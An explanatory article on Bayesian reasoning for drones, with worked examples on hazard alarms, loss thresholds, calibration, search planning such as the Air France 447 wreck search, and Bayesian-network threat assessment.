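# Bayesian decision-making for drones under uncertainty: threat assessment, mission planning and confidence bounds

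## The decisions a drone makes and the probabilities they need

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Whether a drone is flown remotely or flies itself, its actions depend on sensor data that contain errors. Bayesian decision-making is one way to choose actions from such data. It uses each reading to revise the probability of each possible state of the world, assigns a loss to each outcome, and selects the action with the lowest expected loss. Engineers apply it to threats, meaning anything that may harm the aircraft, the mission or people nearby, such as another aircraft, bad weather, jamming or a hostile sensor.

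A survey drone, for example, might photograph a valley along a planned route while a program called a detector checks the camera images for masts, cables and other obstacles. If the detector reports a possible hazard ahead on the route, the drone can continue as planned, look again from where it is or from a better viewpoint, divert around the spot and rejoin the route further on, or abort and fly home.

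A drone's mission decisions sit above the software that keeps it level and on course. *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (Vivaldini, Pěnička and Saska, 2025) describes this upper layer as a sequence of linked decisions about where to go next, which areas to prioritize, and when to end or redirect the mission. The available options depend on the stage of the flight. In the case study in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), a fixed-wing drone flies out to power lines in the mountains, inspects them and returns. Aborting means heading straight back to base, so the drone can choose to abort only on the way out or during the inspection.

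### From an alarm to a probability

Whether the alarm should change the plan depends on how probable a hazard is once the alarm has sounded. Suppose that 1 stretch of route in 100 over this kind of terrain holds a hazard. That figure, 0.01, is the prior, the probability before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Say the detector raises an alarm for 90% of real hazards (its detection rate) and for 5% of clear stretches (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule combines these numbers into the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

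P(hazard | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The vertical bar means "given". Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 10,000 stretches, 100 hold a hazard, and 90 of those trigger an alarm. The other 9,900 are clear, but 495 of them also trigger an alarm, so only 90 of the 585 alarms are real. Most alarms are false because hazards are rare, even though the detector catches nine in ten of them.

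A second alarm is easier to handle in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies the first number by 0.9/0.05, which is 18. One alarm makes the odds 18 to 99, and a second, independent alarm makes them 324 to 99, a probability of about 0.77. The drone's belief is its current posterior, which each new observation updates. Here it covers two states, hazard and no hazard. In *AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated search drones hold a belief over every cell of a map and update it by the same rule.

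A lack of detection is also evidence. If the detector reports nothing, the probability of a hazard drops from 0.01 to about 0.001, provided the camera could see the spot. Li and colleagues scale the detection rate by visibility, so the probability would drop only to about 0.006 if half the stretch were hidden, and would stay at 0.01 if all of it were. In 4,320 simulated searches, drones that treated a lack of detection as proof of absence and set the probability there to zero confirmed 3,316 targets, while drones that applied the likelihoods properly confirmed 3,629.

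When hazards are rare, how far an alarm can be trusted depends mostly on the detector's false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues used recorded flights to estimate the rates of an image detector, which found its target only 63.56% of the time but had a false-alarm rate of 0.0285%. A single alarm from this detector would raise a prior probability of 0.01 to about 0.96.

### Two frames of the same scene

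The figure of 0.77 assumes that the two alarms are independent, given whether the hazard is there. Alarms from successive camera frames rarely are, because a pale streak of rock that looks like a cable in one frame will look like one in the next.

*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that stands still and views a static scene. After a handful of images, further images add no new information. The readings are independent given both the object and its surroundings, but the robot lacks enough detail about the surroundings. The paper therefore uses a mixture model, in which a new reading is independent of the earlier ones with some probability and otherwise depends on them. The probability of independence increases as the robot moves away from its earlier viewpoints.

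Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard detector's second frame repeats the first. A second alarm then has probability 0.95 if the hazard is real and 0.525 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 18, and the posterior is just under 0.25. If every later frame repeats the first, the posterior stays at 0.15 however many frames agree.

Velez and colleagues compared their planner in simulation with one that treated readings as independent. In a test with two text signs and two decoys, 93% of the detections their planner accepted were real, compared with 54% for the other, which took a shorter path and became overconfident. The gap can't be attributed to the independence assumption alone, because the planners also searched in different ways and each had only 20 runs. The order reversed in a test with four doors and six decoys, where the planner that assumed independence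 reached 70% and one using a simpler version of the correlation model reached 53%, though the second found more of the doors.

Li and colleagues ran a harsher test. In 128 simulated searches with no target, they forced the first eight readings to be positive. Planners that assumed the readings were independent "confirmed" the absent target in 125 searches, while a filter that allowed for a sensor stuck in one state did so in 58. The group then added a check to a variant of this filter, requiring the drone to turn to a view that should be empty and get a negative reading there. The check cut false confirmations to zero, but it also reduced true confirmations from 1,230 to 1,131 in 1,728 searches with a real target.

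When errors are independent, a second reading makes a confirmation much more reliable. In the 4,320 searches, stopping at the first alarm led to a false confirmation 30.42% of the time. Requiring two positive readings and a belief of at least 95% cut that to 0.67%, but raised the average number of observations from about 18 to 26.

### From a probability to a choice

To act on a posterior of 0.15, the drone also needs a loss for each outcome. Suppose diverting has a loss of 5, in minutes of battery or any other common unit, and flying into the hazard has a loss of 20. Continuing along a clear route adds no loss. If p is the probability of a hazard, continuing has an expected loss of 20p, while diverting has a loss of 5 whether or not the hazard is there. Diverting is better when 20p > 5, or p > 0.25.

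After one alarm, the expected loss from continuing is about 3, so the drone should continue. After two independent alarms it is about 15, and the drone should divert. With the half-repeated frames it is 4.95, slightly less than the loss from diverting, so the drone should continue. The same two alarms therefore lead to opposite actions under different assumptions about the camera.

The threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Meteorologists have long used this ratio, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather forecaster, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. Another common version of the threshold, given in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop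 Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. The two versions agree as long as one counts the costs the same way. If a needless diversion wastes 5 and a missed hazard costs 15 more than the diversion would have, the threshold is 5/(5 + 15), which is again 0.25.

A drone that diverted at every alarm would do worse than one with no detector. It would divert on 5.85% of stretches and still hit the hazards that the detector missed, for an average loss of about 0.31 per stretch. Ignoring the alarms would give an average loss of 0.01 × 20, or 0.20.

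The decision depends heavily on the loss assigned to an encounter, which no sensor can measure. If hitting the hazard carried a loss of 100, the threshold would be 0.05 and one alarm would be enough to justify diverting. *GenCast* gives ratios between about 0.01 and 0.2 as typical for severe weather. At 0.01, our drone would be close to diverting before any alarm sounded, which is a reason to plan another route.

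The list of actions need not match the list of hypotheses. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) makes this explicit for classifiers, which may be able to abstain as well as choose a class. For the drone, aborting is another row in the loss table. It becomes attractive when the diversion is itself risky or uses battery needed for the flight home. Looking again also belongs in the table, but its value comes from the chance that the result will change the choice.

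### Intervals and coverage

A hazard is either on the route or not, so the single number 0.15 fully describes how probable it is on the evidence so far. An interval is used for an unknown quantity, such as a wind speed, a distance or the detector's false-alarm rate.

Suppose testers ran the detector over 100 clear stretches and counted 5 false alarms. The observed false-alarm rate is 0.05, but the true rate remains uncertain. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 0.02 to 0.11. One alarm would imply a hazard with probability 0.29 at the bottom of that range, which calls for a diversion, but only 0.08 at the top, which does not. For a single decision at the costs above, the drone can average over the possible rates, which gives a hazard probability of 0.13, and continue. A cautious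 operator might prefer to act on the upper risk bound of 0.29 and divert.

A credible interval expresses belief given one set of data. Coverage is how often the intervals a method produces contain the true value over repeated use. If the prior and the likelihood describe the world correctly, 95% credible intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average. If the model is wrong, they can contain it far less often. Detecting this requires testing the method on cases where the true value is known, because the interval alone doesn't show it.

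Li and colleagues made such a check for intervals around the predicted usefulness of viewpoints. They built the intervals from past errors rather than from a posterior, and aimed for 97.5% coverage. Intervals from fresh calibration data covered every candidate viewpoint in 97.78% of 6,348 test cases. Intervals carried over from an earlier calibration did so in 99.89%, but they were wider than necessary. Within the same computing budget, they determined the drone's next move in 3,566 of 6,480 simulated worlds, compared with 5,260 for the fresh intervals.

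Correct coverage can also hide a poor model of the errors. In a controlled experiment, *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) gave a robot's estimator the right probability for each feature of a scene, but a shared disturbance made the errors occur together, while the estimator assumed they were independent. Its coverage remained correct, but the set of states it had to retain as possibilities grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. The usual shortcut of committing to a single estimated state failed badly under the same errors.

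### Ignorance and variation

Some of the drone's uncertainty is aleatory (or aleatoric), meaning that it comes from real variation, such as gusts that differ from one minute to the next or sensor noise that changes between frames. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of something fixed, such as whether a mast stands on the ridge or what the detector's false-alarm rate is. The usual test for telling them apart, as in *JUCAL* (2026), is whether more data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty. More test flights narrow the interval around the false-alarm rate but do not reduce the variation in gusts.

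The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can shrink the supposedly irreducible part, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says the same of richer models that track more hidden variables. Gusts that a drone with no wind sensor models as random may be partly predictable for one that carries a terrain map.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that the test can fail outright. Suppose observations at one place are fresh coin flips unrelated to a hidden coin, while a single observation at a second place reveals that coin. Someone who collects data only at the first place will know no more about the hidden coin after a million observations than at the start. A drone operator whose detector data come only from summer fields has much the same problem over snow. Another thousand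 summer flights may not help estimate the detector's false-alarm rate there, but a few winter flights would.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the two labels with measures derived from a particular decision and its losses. This is sensible advice for the survey drone, which has to identify which observation, if any, could move its belief across 0.25.

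### Calibration

The threshold rule uses the stated probability as given. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), which applies the same cost ratio to icy roads, states that the ratio is the right threshold if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Across all forecasts of 0.7, for example, the event should happen about 70% of the time.

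The table gives the expected counts for the survey drone over 40,000 stretches of route. The drone takes a second frame after every first alarm and computes its probabilities as if the frames were independent. The counts are given first for frames that are independent, then for second frames that always repeat the first.

| Readings | Stated probability | Hazards, independent frames | Observed frequency | Hazards, repeated frames | Observed frequency |
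|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.001 | 40 of 37,660 | 0.001 | 40 of 37,660 | 0.001 |
| Alarm, then silence | 0.02 | 36 of 1,917 | 0.02 | never occurs | – |
| Two alarms | 0.77 | 324 of 423 | 0.77 | 360 of 2,340 | 0.15 |

The drone is perfectly calibrated when frames are independent, but it does the same arithmetic when frames are repeated. It then diverts 2,340 times at a stated probability of 0.77, although the hazard is present in only 15% of those cases.

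Real forecasts have smaller faults of this kind. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of rain forecasts for 42 American locations with the weather that followed. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But of the 4,930 times the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Someone who takes precautions when the chance of rain is above 10% would have taken them every time, even though the actual frequency of rain was too low to justify them.

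A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. A drone that assigned 0.01 to every stretch would be calibrated but would never divert. Bickel and Kim call forecasts sharp when they lie close to 0 or 1. Brier had already remarked in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the most useful forecasts generally fall into the extreme classes. Brier's comparison of 85 rain forecasts suggested that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

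*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared images from drones, reports that an image detector's estimated calibration error changes substantially depending on whether it is averaged over single detections or whole images. Detectors attach a confidence to each object they find, but *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that they give no explicit estimate of uncertainty for the areas where they find nothing. They are often overconfident that these areas are safe. For the survey drone, these areas are the first row of the table, where it flies on without an alarm and 40 of the 400 hazards lie.

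## Searching for a lost target: from the 1940s to drones

Until a search succeeds, almost every reading is empty, so a searcher has to learn mainly from finding nothing. The US Navy developed a mathematical theory of how to do this during the Second World War, in response to German submarines in the Atlantic (Gurley and Stone, 2016). The Navy later applied it to a hydrogen bomb lost in the Mediterranean in 1966 and to the submarine *Scorpion*, lost near the Azores in 1968, according to *Minimum time search in uncertain dynamic domains with complex sensorial platforms* (2014). Computers took over the calculations in the 1970s. Richardson, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering*, date the Navy's first computer system for this to 1972 and the Coast Guard's to 1974.

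### The map and the empty search

Search planners divide the region into areas or grid cells and give each a probability of holding the target, called its probability of area. Suppose a missing walker is in one of two areas, with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. One drone sweep finds the walker 80% of the time if the walker is in the area swept. The first area is the better place to start, because a sweep there succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.32 in the second.

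If the sweep fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the first area's probability by 0.2, the chance of missing a walker who is there. That leaves 0.12 for the first area and 0.4 for the second. The two numbers add up to 0.52, which was the probability that the sweep would fail, and dividing by this total gives the posterior:

P(first area | nothing found) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23

The second area now has probability 0.77, so the drone should search it next. If that sweep also fails, the rule will have multiplied both areas' probabilities by the same 0.2, so they return to 0.6 and 0.4 and the drone should go back to the first area.

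Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, state the general planning problem. A searcher with T hours available chooses the hours zⱼ to spend in each cell j to maximize the sum of p(j) × bⱼ(zⱼ), where p(j) is the probability that the target is in the cell and bⱼ(zⱼ) is the probability of detecting it there in zⱼ hours. Returns diminish as the searcher spends more time in one cell. For the walker, sweeping the first area twice would succeed with probability 0.576, while sweeping each area once would succeed with probability 0.8.

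If the target can move, the probabilities must also be updated for movement between sweeps. Suppose the walker has a 10% chance of crossing from either area to the other before the drone's next pass. After the first failed sweep, the probability that the walker is in the first area then rises from 0.23 to 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.28. On a full grid, a motion model moves some of each cell's probability to other cells in the same way.

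*Occupancy Based Map Searching Using Heterogeneous Teams of Autonomous Vehicles* (Lum, Rysdyk and Pongpunwattana, 2006) uses a substitute that takes less computation. Each cell has a score that drifts back toward a nominal value the longer the cell goes unobserved. This sends vehicles back to places they have not seen for a while, but it doesn't indicate where the target has gone.

### Drifting objects and the Coast Guard

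At sea, much of the motion model is based on wind and current. The US Coast Guard has used its Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS) since January 2007. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) describes how SAROPS represents belief with particles, which are simulated paths that each carry a probability. The user describes one or more scenarios of what may have happened, weights each one, and runs up to 10,000 particles per scenario. Random variation in the winds and currents spreads the particles out.

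After a failed search, SAROPS multiplies each particle's probability by the chance that every search leg would have missed it, and then normalizes. Different particles can represent different drifting objects, such as a raft or a person in the water. A raft is easier to see, so a failed search in good visibility lowers its probability much more than that of a person. The program then assigns each aircraft or ship a rectangle to cover in parallel tracks and adjusts the rectangles to raise the overall probability of success.

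Stone (2014) writes in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that Coast Guard officers with no special training in Bayesian statistics use the program every day. Gurley and Stone credit it with helping to save John Aldridge, who fell from a lobster boat off Long Island one night in July 2013 while the only other person aboard slept. Nobody knew when or where he had gone overboard.

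### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. Investigators calculated that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the last reported position. Ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. A sonar search that August also failed.

In 2010, sonar teams searched a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had computed by tracing debris and bodies back through estimated currents. The group had removed the trajectories it considered outliers and called the rectangle a 95% confidence zone, but the wreck was not there. One miss does not prove a 95% method wrong, but Stone points out that a Bayesian version of the same analysis gave the rectangle a very low probability. That version used the group's estimates of the currents but added uncertainty about them.

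The French accident investigators then asked Stone and colleagues for a map that used all the available information. Its prior gave a weight of 0.35 to a uniform distribution over the circle, 0.35 to one based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at altitude, and 0.30 to one based on the backward drift. The group then updated the map for each failed search. For the listening search, it assumed that a ship passing within 1,730 meters would detect a working beacon 90% of the time and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The two beacons might have survived or failed together, or independently of each other, and a weighted average of these cases gave a detection probability of 0.77.

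The group had doubts about the beacons, so it drew a second map on the assumption that both were dead. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of this map, in water that the listening ships had already covered. Searchers found it on April 3, 2011, after a week. A recovered beacon gave no signal when the investigators connected it to a fully charged battery.

Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a single joint belief over the state of the beacons and the wreck's location would have been better than two maps. In the two-area example, suppose the areas have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a ship detects a working beacon 90% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that no beacon works. A failed pass over the first area lowers its probability to about 0.30 and raises the chance of dead beacons to about 0.35. A second listening pass there would succeed with probability 0.08. A planner that treated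 the passes as independent and applied the average detection rate of 0.72 again would estimate that probability at 0.21, which is the same mistake as counting repeated camera frames as new evidence. Sonar doesn't need a beacon, so a sonar pass over the same area with a 90% detection rate would succeed with probability 0.27.

Stone and colleagues conclude that not using Bayesian methods to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, replies that differences in information and beliefs may have mattered more than the technique, and that the people who used the technique well deserve the credit. The analysis of the beacons supports Welsh's point, since Bayes' rule produced two quite different maps under two assumptions about the sensor.

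### Two objectives for an airborne searcher

A ship or aircraft can't distribute its effort freely over a map, because it has to fly or sail from one cell to the next. Bourgault, Furukawa and Durrant-Whyte (2006), in *Optimal Search for a Lost Target in a Bayesian World*, built this constraint into a formulation for a single drone. At each step the drone spreads its belief with a motion model, takes a reading and updates. Let qₖ be the probability that reading k finds nothing, given that all the earlier ones found nothing. For the first sweep in the walker example, it was 0.52. Then:

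- Qₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ is the probability that the target is still undetected after k readings.
- Pₖ = 1 − Qₖ is the cumulative probability of detection.
- pₖ = Qₖ₋₁ × (1 − qₖ) is the probability that the first detection comes at reading k.
- The mean time to detection is the sum of k × pₖ over all k.

A drone can aim for the highest Pₖ by a deadline or for the lowest mean time to detection. If it plans only one step ahead, both aims lead to the same move, the one with the best chance of detection on the next reading. Over longer horizons, they can lead to different paths.

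Suppose the target is in the area beside the drone's take-off point with probability 0.4, and in an area 20 minutes' flight away with probability 0.6. Each area takes 10 minutes to sweep, and a sweep never misses the target. With 30 minutes of flying time, the drone can sweep only one of the areas, so the cumulative probability of finding the target is 0.6 if it flies straight to the far area and 0.4 if it stays near. The far area is therefore the better choice under the first objective. If fresh batteries allow the search to continue until it succeeds, and each find is counted at the end of a sweep, starting near takes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 minutes on average. Starting far takes 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 minutes, so under the second objective the drone should search the near area first.

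The mean time to detection is harder to compute because it is an infinite sum. Bourgault and colleagues cut the sum off at the planning horizon but, taken literally, this gives the best score to a path that never finds anything. Assigning a time beyond the horizon to every case in which the target is not detected would fix this.

Their simulations used only the cumulative probability, since fuel limits the flight. A drone searched for a life raft in an area 2 km square with a sensor that reached about 400 meters. A greedy path, planned one second ahead, went straight to the peak of the map and then spiraled outward, reaching a cumulative probability of 0.59 after 120 seconds. A path planned for the full 120 seconds spiraled inward and reached 0.77. Crossing the peak early scatters the remaining probability outward, where it takes longer to collect, while circling first pushes it toward the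 center for the final passes. The greedy path was ahead at the start, so a drone that might be recalled early could still do better with it.

When the raft drifted, the greedy planner reached 0.71 after 300 seconds. Looking 30 seconds ahead and replanning every 10 seconds raised this to 0.87 but took about 25 times as much computation.

### Large areas

Those 30 seconds of lookahead cover 1.5 km at the simulated drone's speed. If the most probable places are tens of kilometers away, a short-horizon planner has no information within its horizon for choosing a direction. Extending the horizon multiplies the number of possible paths, and a larger grid makes every update slower. Planning the best path over a probability map is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so Lin (2009) uses approximations in *UAV Intelligent Path Planning for Wilderness Search and Rescue*.

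Bernardini, Fox and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging Probabilistic Reasoning in Deterministic Planning for Large-Scale Autonomous Search-and-Tracking*, make the problem smaller by planning with whole maneuvers. Their simulated drone has lost sight of a car somewhere in a region of Scotland about 100 km square. The program first simulates 10,000 cars driving to 15 possible towns. For each five-minute interval, it picks the two places where most of them would be and creates a spiral or back-and-forth search pattern around each. Each pattern is available only while the car could plausibly be there. A general-purpose planner then spends a minute choosing a sequence of patterns.

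A detection ends the search, so the plan needs no branches for what the drone might see. When the planner adds a pattern, it assumes that all the earlier ones failed and uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of the destinations they covered. It scores a plan by the probability of finding the car minus a small multiple of the expected time.

In one example, 21 of 25 equally likely destinations lie along one branch of the road network. A plan that always searches the most probable place according to the original simulation never leaves that branch, so it fails 16% of the time even with a perfect sensor. A plan that updates the probabilities after each failed search and tries the other branch fails only 0.2% of the time with a detection rate of 0.9.

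Over 15 routes with 1,000 runs each, the hybrid planner followed the car to its destination in 56% of the runs in which the drone had lost it. A planner that used the same kind of simulation but ignored failed searches did so in 10%. This is good evidence that updating on failed searches helps. Bernardini and colleagues left out short-horizon Bayesian planners because these work with areas of about 1 km square and horizons of a minute or two, so the results do not measure the hybrid planner's advantage over them.

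More recent work lets the drone do the calculation itself. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling*, Angelis and Boukas (2026) describe a program that estimates the growing area where someone who fell overboard may be. They report a success rate above 80% even when the drone starts 20 minutes after the fall.

### Priors from lost people

Planners of land searches use records of where earlier searchers found people, because land has no equivalent of ocean drift. In the common model, circles around the point where planning starts contain 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of past cases of the same kind. *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* (Sava, Twardy and colleagues, 2015) uses tables in which the radii for hikers in temperate mountains are 0.7, 1.9, 3.6 and 11.3 miles. The inner circle and the band between 1.9 and 3.6 miles each hold a quarter of the probability,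 but the band is 19 times as large, so searching a square mile of the band is on average one nineteenth as likely to find the hiker as searching a square mile of the inner circle.

Sava and colleagues tested such maps on 376 real cases. A random map would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The circles scored 0.78, so a searcher working from the most to the least probable cell would cover about 11% of the map on average before reaching the person. A model that counted the ridges between the starting point and the person scored 0.61, and a combination of the two models scored 0.81. The circles scored much higher in New York (0.84) than in Arizona (0.63).

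The score depends only on the ranking of the cells, so it can't be used to check whether the probabilities are calibrated. The counts in the same paper allow a rough check, since 33 of 355 people (9%) were outside the 95% circle, compared with the expected 5%.

Newer maps add detail. *SAREnv* (2025), a set of 60 test scenarios for search drones, fits a smooth curve to the distances and gives extra weight to the kinds of terrain where searchers have tended to find people. *Optimising wilderness missing person search through the application of machine learning* (Ewers, 2026) simulates lost people from psychological profiles and reports a close match with historical data. Search teams seldom follow the single best plan from such a model, according to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026).

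The largest maps in *SAREnv* end at the 95% circle and put all of the probability inside it. That is acceptable for comparing planners but dangerous in a real search, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose searchers assign 5% to the region outside the circle and then sweep everything inside at a detection rate of 0.8. The probability that the person is outside rises to 0.21 after one failed sweep and 0.57 after two, so the search should then move outward. If the searchers had assigned zero to the outside, the probability would have stayed at zero after every failed sweep. Welsh similarly says that the search for flight 447 would not have found the wreck if the analysts had ruled out the water covered by the listening ships.

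Normalization hides this error because the map always adds up to one, even when the search is going badly. A low total before normalization is the warning sign. If the person were inside the circle, two failed sweeps would have had a probability of only 0.04. Stone and colleagues responded to a similar warning. They thought it unlikely that aircraft would have searched for almost six days without seeing any debris, so they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. This kept those six days from counting too heavily against the places the aircraft had covered.

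## Estimating threats with Bayesian networks

Threat assessment estimates what an object is and what it is likely to do next. It has to combine different kinds of cues, such as a bearing from a camera, a height from a radio receiver and whether the object matches a flight plan. The simplest method is adding up points. *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* (Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues) gives an example in which an aircraft's threat is scored from 0 to 10, with up to six points for its apparent intent and up to four for its capability.

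Such a score is hard to act on because a drone can't compare six points with a probability threshold of 0.25, and the total is the same whether one aircraft in ten is dangerous or one in ten thousand. *The Situation Assessment of UAVs* (2023) lists further faults in two scoring methods still in use. The analytic hierarchy process relies heavily on an expert's judgment of how much each factor matters, so inaccurate judgment leads to large errors. TOPSIS, which ranks objects by their distance from an ideal case, can't assess a single object and may give the opposite of the right answer when there are several.

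The expert systems built before 1990 also handled uncertain knowledge poorly, according to Benavoli and colleagues. Judea Pearl introduced Bayesian networks in 1985, and by the 2000s they had become the main technique in published work on threat assessment.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a parent to a child that depends on it directly. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a prior instead. The arrows never form a loop, so the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product of table entries:

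P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A Bayesian network can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed to estimate a threat. Suppose an aircraft's course has two possible values and the drone has ten yes-or-no cues about it. Listing every combination would take 2,047 probabilities, while a network in which each cue depends only on the course needs 21. This network assumes that the cues are independent of one another once the course is known. A cue can come from any source with a table of error rates, including a language model.

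Inference means fixing the observed variables at their values, summing the product over the unknown ones and normalizing the result. Larger networks often use the junction tree algorithm, which groups neighboring variables and passes sums between the groups. It gives the exact answer without listing every combination of values.

A Bayesian network can use the same tables to reason from causes to effects or from effects back to causes. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) describes a network by Schumann and others (2011) for detecting threats inside the aircraft. In their scenario, a nearly full file system delays control messages, and the delay makes the whole aircraft oscillate. No software error appears, so the network has to infer from the oscillation whether the software or the pilot's inputs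 caused it.

### An unidentified aircraft, reading by reading

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph at each time step and adds an arrow from the state at one step to the state at the next. Suppose an unidentified aircraft near the survey drone is either passing or on a conflicting course, with a prior of 0.1 for conflicting. Between readings it keeps to the same kind of course with probability 0.9 (its persistence) and switches with probability 0.1. The drone's camera reports whether the aircraft's bearing is steady, which is a warning sign because an aircraft on a collision course stays in the same direction as it approaches. A radio receiver reports whether the difference in height is shrinking. The tables for the two cues are:

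| Cue | Probability if conflicting | Probability if passing |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing is steady | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Height gap is closing | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At the first reading the bearing is steady but the height gap is not closing. The second cue therefore contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a conflicting course and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a passing one:

P(conflicting | first reading) = (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.032 / 0.158 ≈ 0.20

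Before the second reading, the drone accounts for a possible change of course by updating its belief to 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1, or about 0.26, just as a motion model moves probability between the cells of a search map. The second reading is the same as the first and raises the belief to 0.45. The third reading also shows the height gap closing, and the belief reaches 0.87.

Distant aircraft can hold a nearly steady bearing even if they will pass well clear, so a passing aircraft might show a steady bearing with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. The last column gives the result of changing only this entry.

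| Reading | Bearing | Height gap | Belief before | Belief after | Belief after, with the changed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steady | not closing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | steady | not closing | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 3 | steady | closing | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

A drone that gives way when its belief exceeds 0.25 does so after the second reading with the original table and after the third with the changed one. Changing a different entry by the same amount, so that the height gap closes on 80% of conflicting courses instead of 60%, lowers the final belief only to 0.80 but also delays the maneuver by one reading.

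The persistence table must be set as carefully as the cue probabilities. If conflicting and passing courses each had a 0.9 probability of persisting at each step, a drone that received no readings would still see its belief in a conflict rise from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.24 and then 0.30, and would give way. The belief would settle at 0.5. If passing aircraft switched to a conflicting course only 1% of the time per step, the belief would instead settle near 0.09 without readings, and would reach 0.79 after the three readings in the table.

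Missing cues cause less trouble in a Bayesian network than in a scoring rule. If the radio receiver had been silent at the first reading, the drone would have left out the height factor and reached a belief of 0.31. A reading that the height gap is not closing lowers the belief to 0.20. A rule that awards points for each warning sign would normally give both cases the same score.

### Expert tables and learned tables

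The entries in a real network come from experts, data or both. The usual check on an expert's figures is sensitivity analysis, which varies an entry over a plausible range and records how the output changes. If the chance of a steady bearing from a passing aircraft could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the final belief in the example ranges from 0.97 down to 0.49. That range is wide, so this is the entry that most needs measuring.

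The simplest way to learn an entry is to count. Suppose testers tracked ten passing aircraft and one held a steady bearing. The entry is then 0.1, and the final belief is 0.97. If none had held steady, the entry would be zero, and a single steady bearing would make a conflict certain whatever the other cues showed. This is the same error as assigning zero probability to part of a search area.

Bayesian learning avoids it by adding imaginary cases that represent prior knowledge. If an expert guesses 0.3 and that guess counts as much as ten more aircraft, the entry becomes (1 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.2, the figure in the original table. After 1,000 tracked aircraft, the expert's guess would hardly affect the entry.

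Experts often find it easier to rank probabilities than to give their values. For example, they may say that a steady bearing is more common on conflicting courses than on passing ones. *The Situation Assessment of UAVs* turns such statements into numbers by drawing many random probability tables that satisfy them and averaging the tables. It then sets an interval around each average entry and searches within these intervals for the values that best fit the data. The method was the most accurate of five in tests on four standard networks. The drone network, which infers another aircraft's intention from its type and relative motion, was tested on a single assumed scenario.

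Data can also determine the network's arrows. In *A Threat Assessment Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Based on Bayesian Networks*, Di, Gao and colleagues (2018) present a method for cases where data are scarce. They select and prepare the input variables for a scenario with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, learn the network's structure with a modified BIC score, and compute the threat probability with the junction tree algorithm. They report that their experiments show the method is usable with small data sets.

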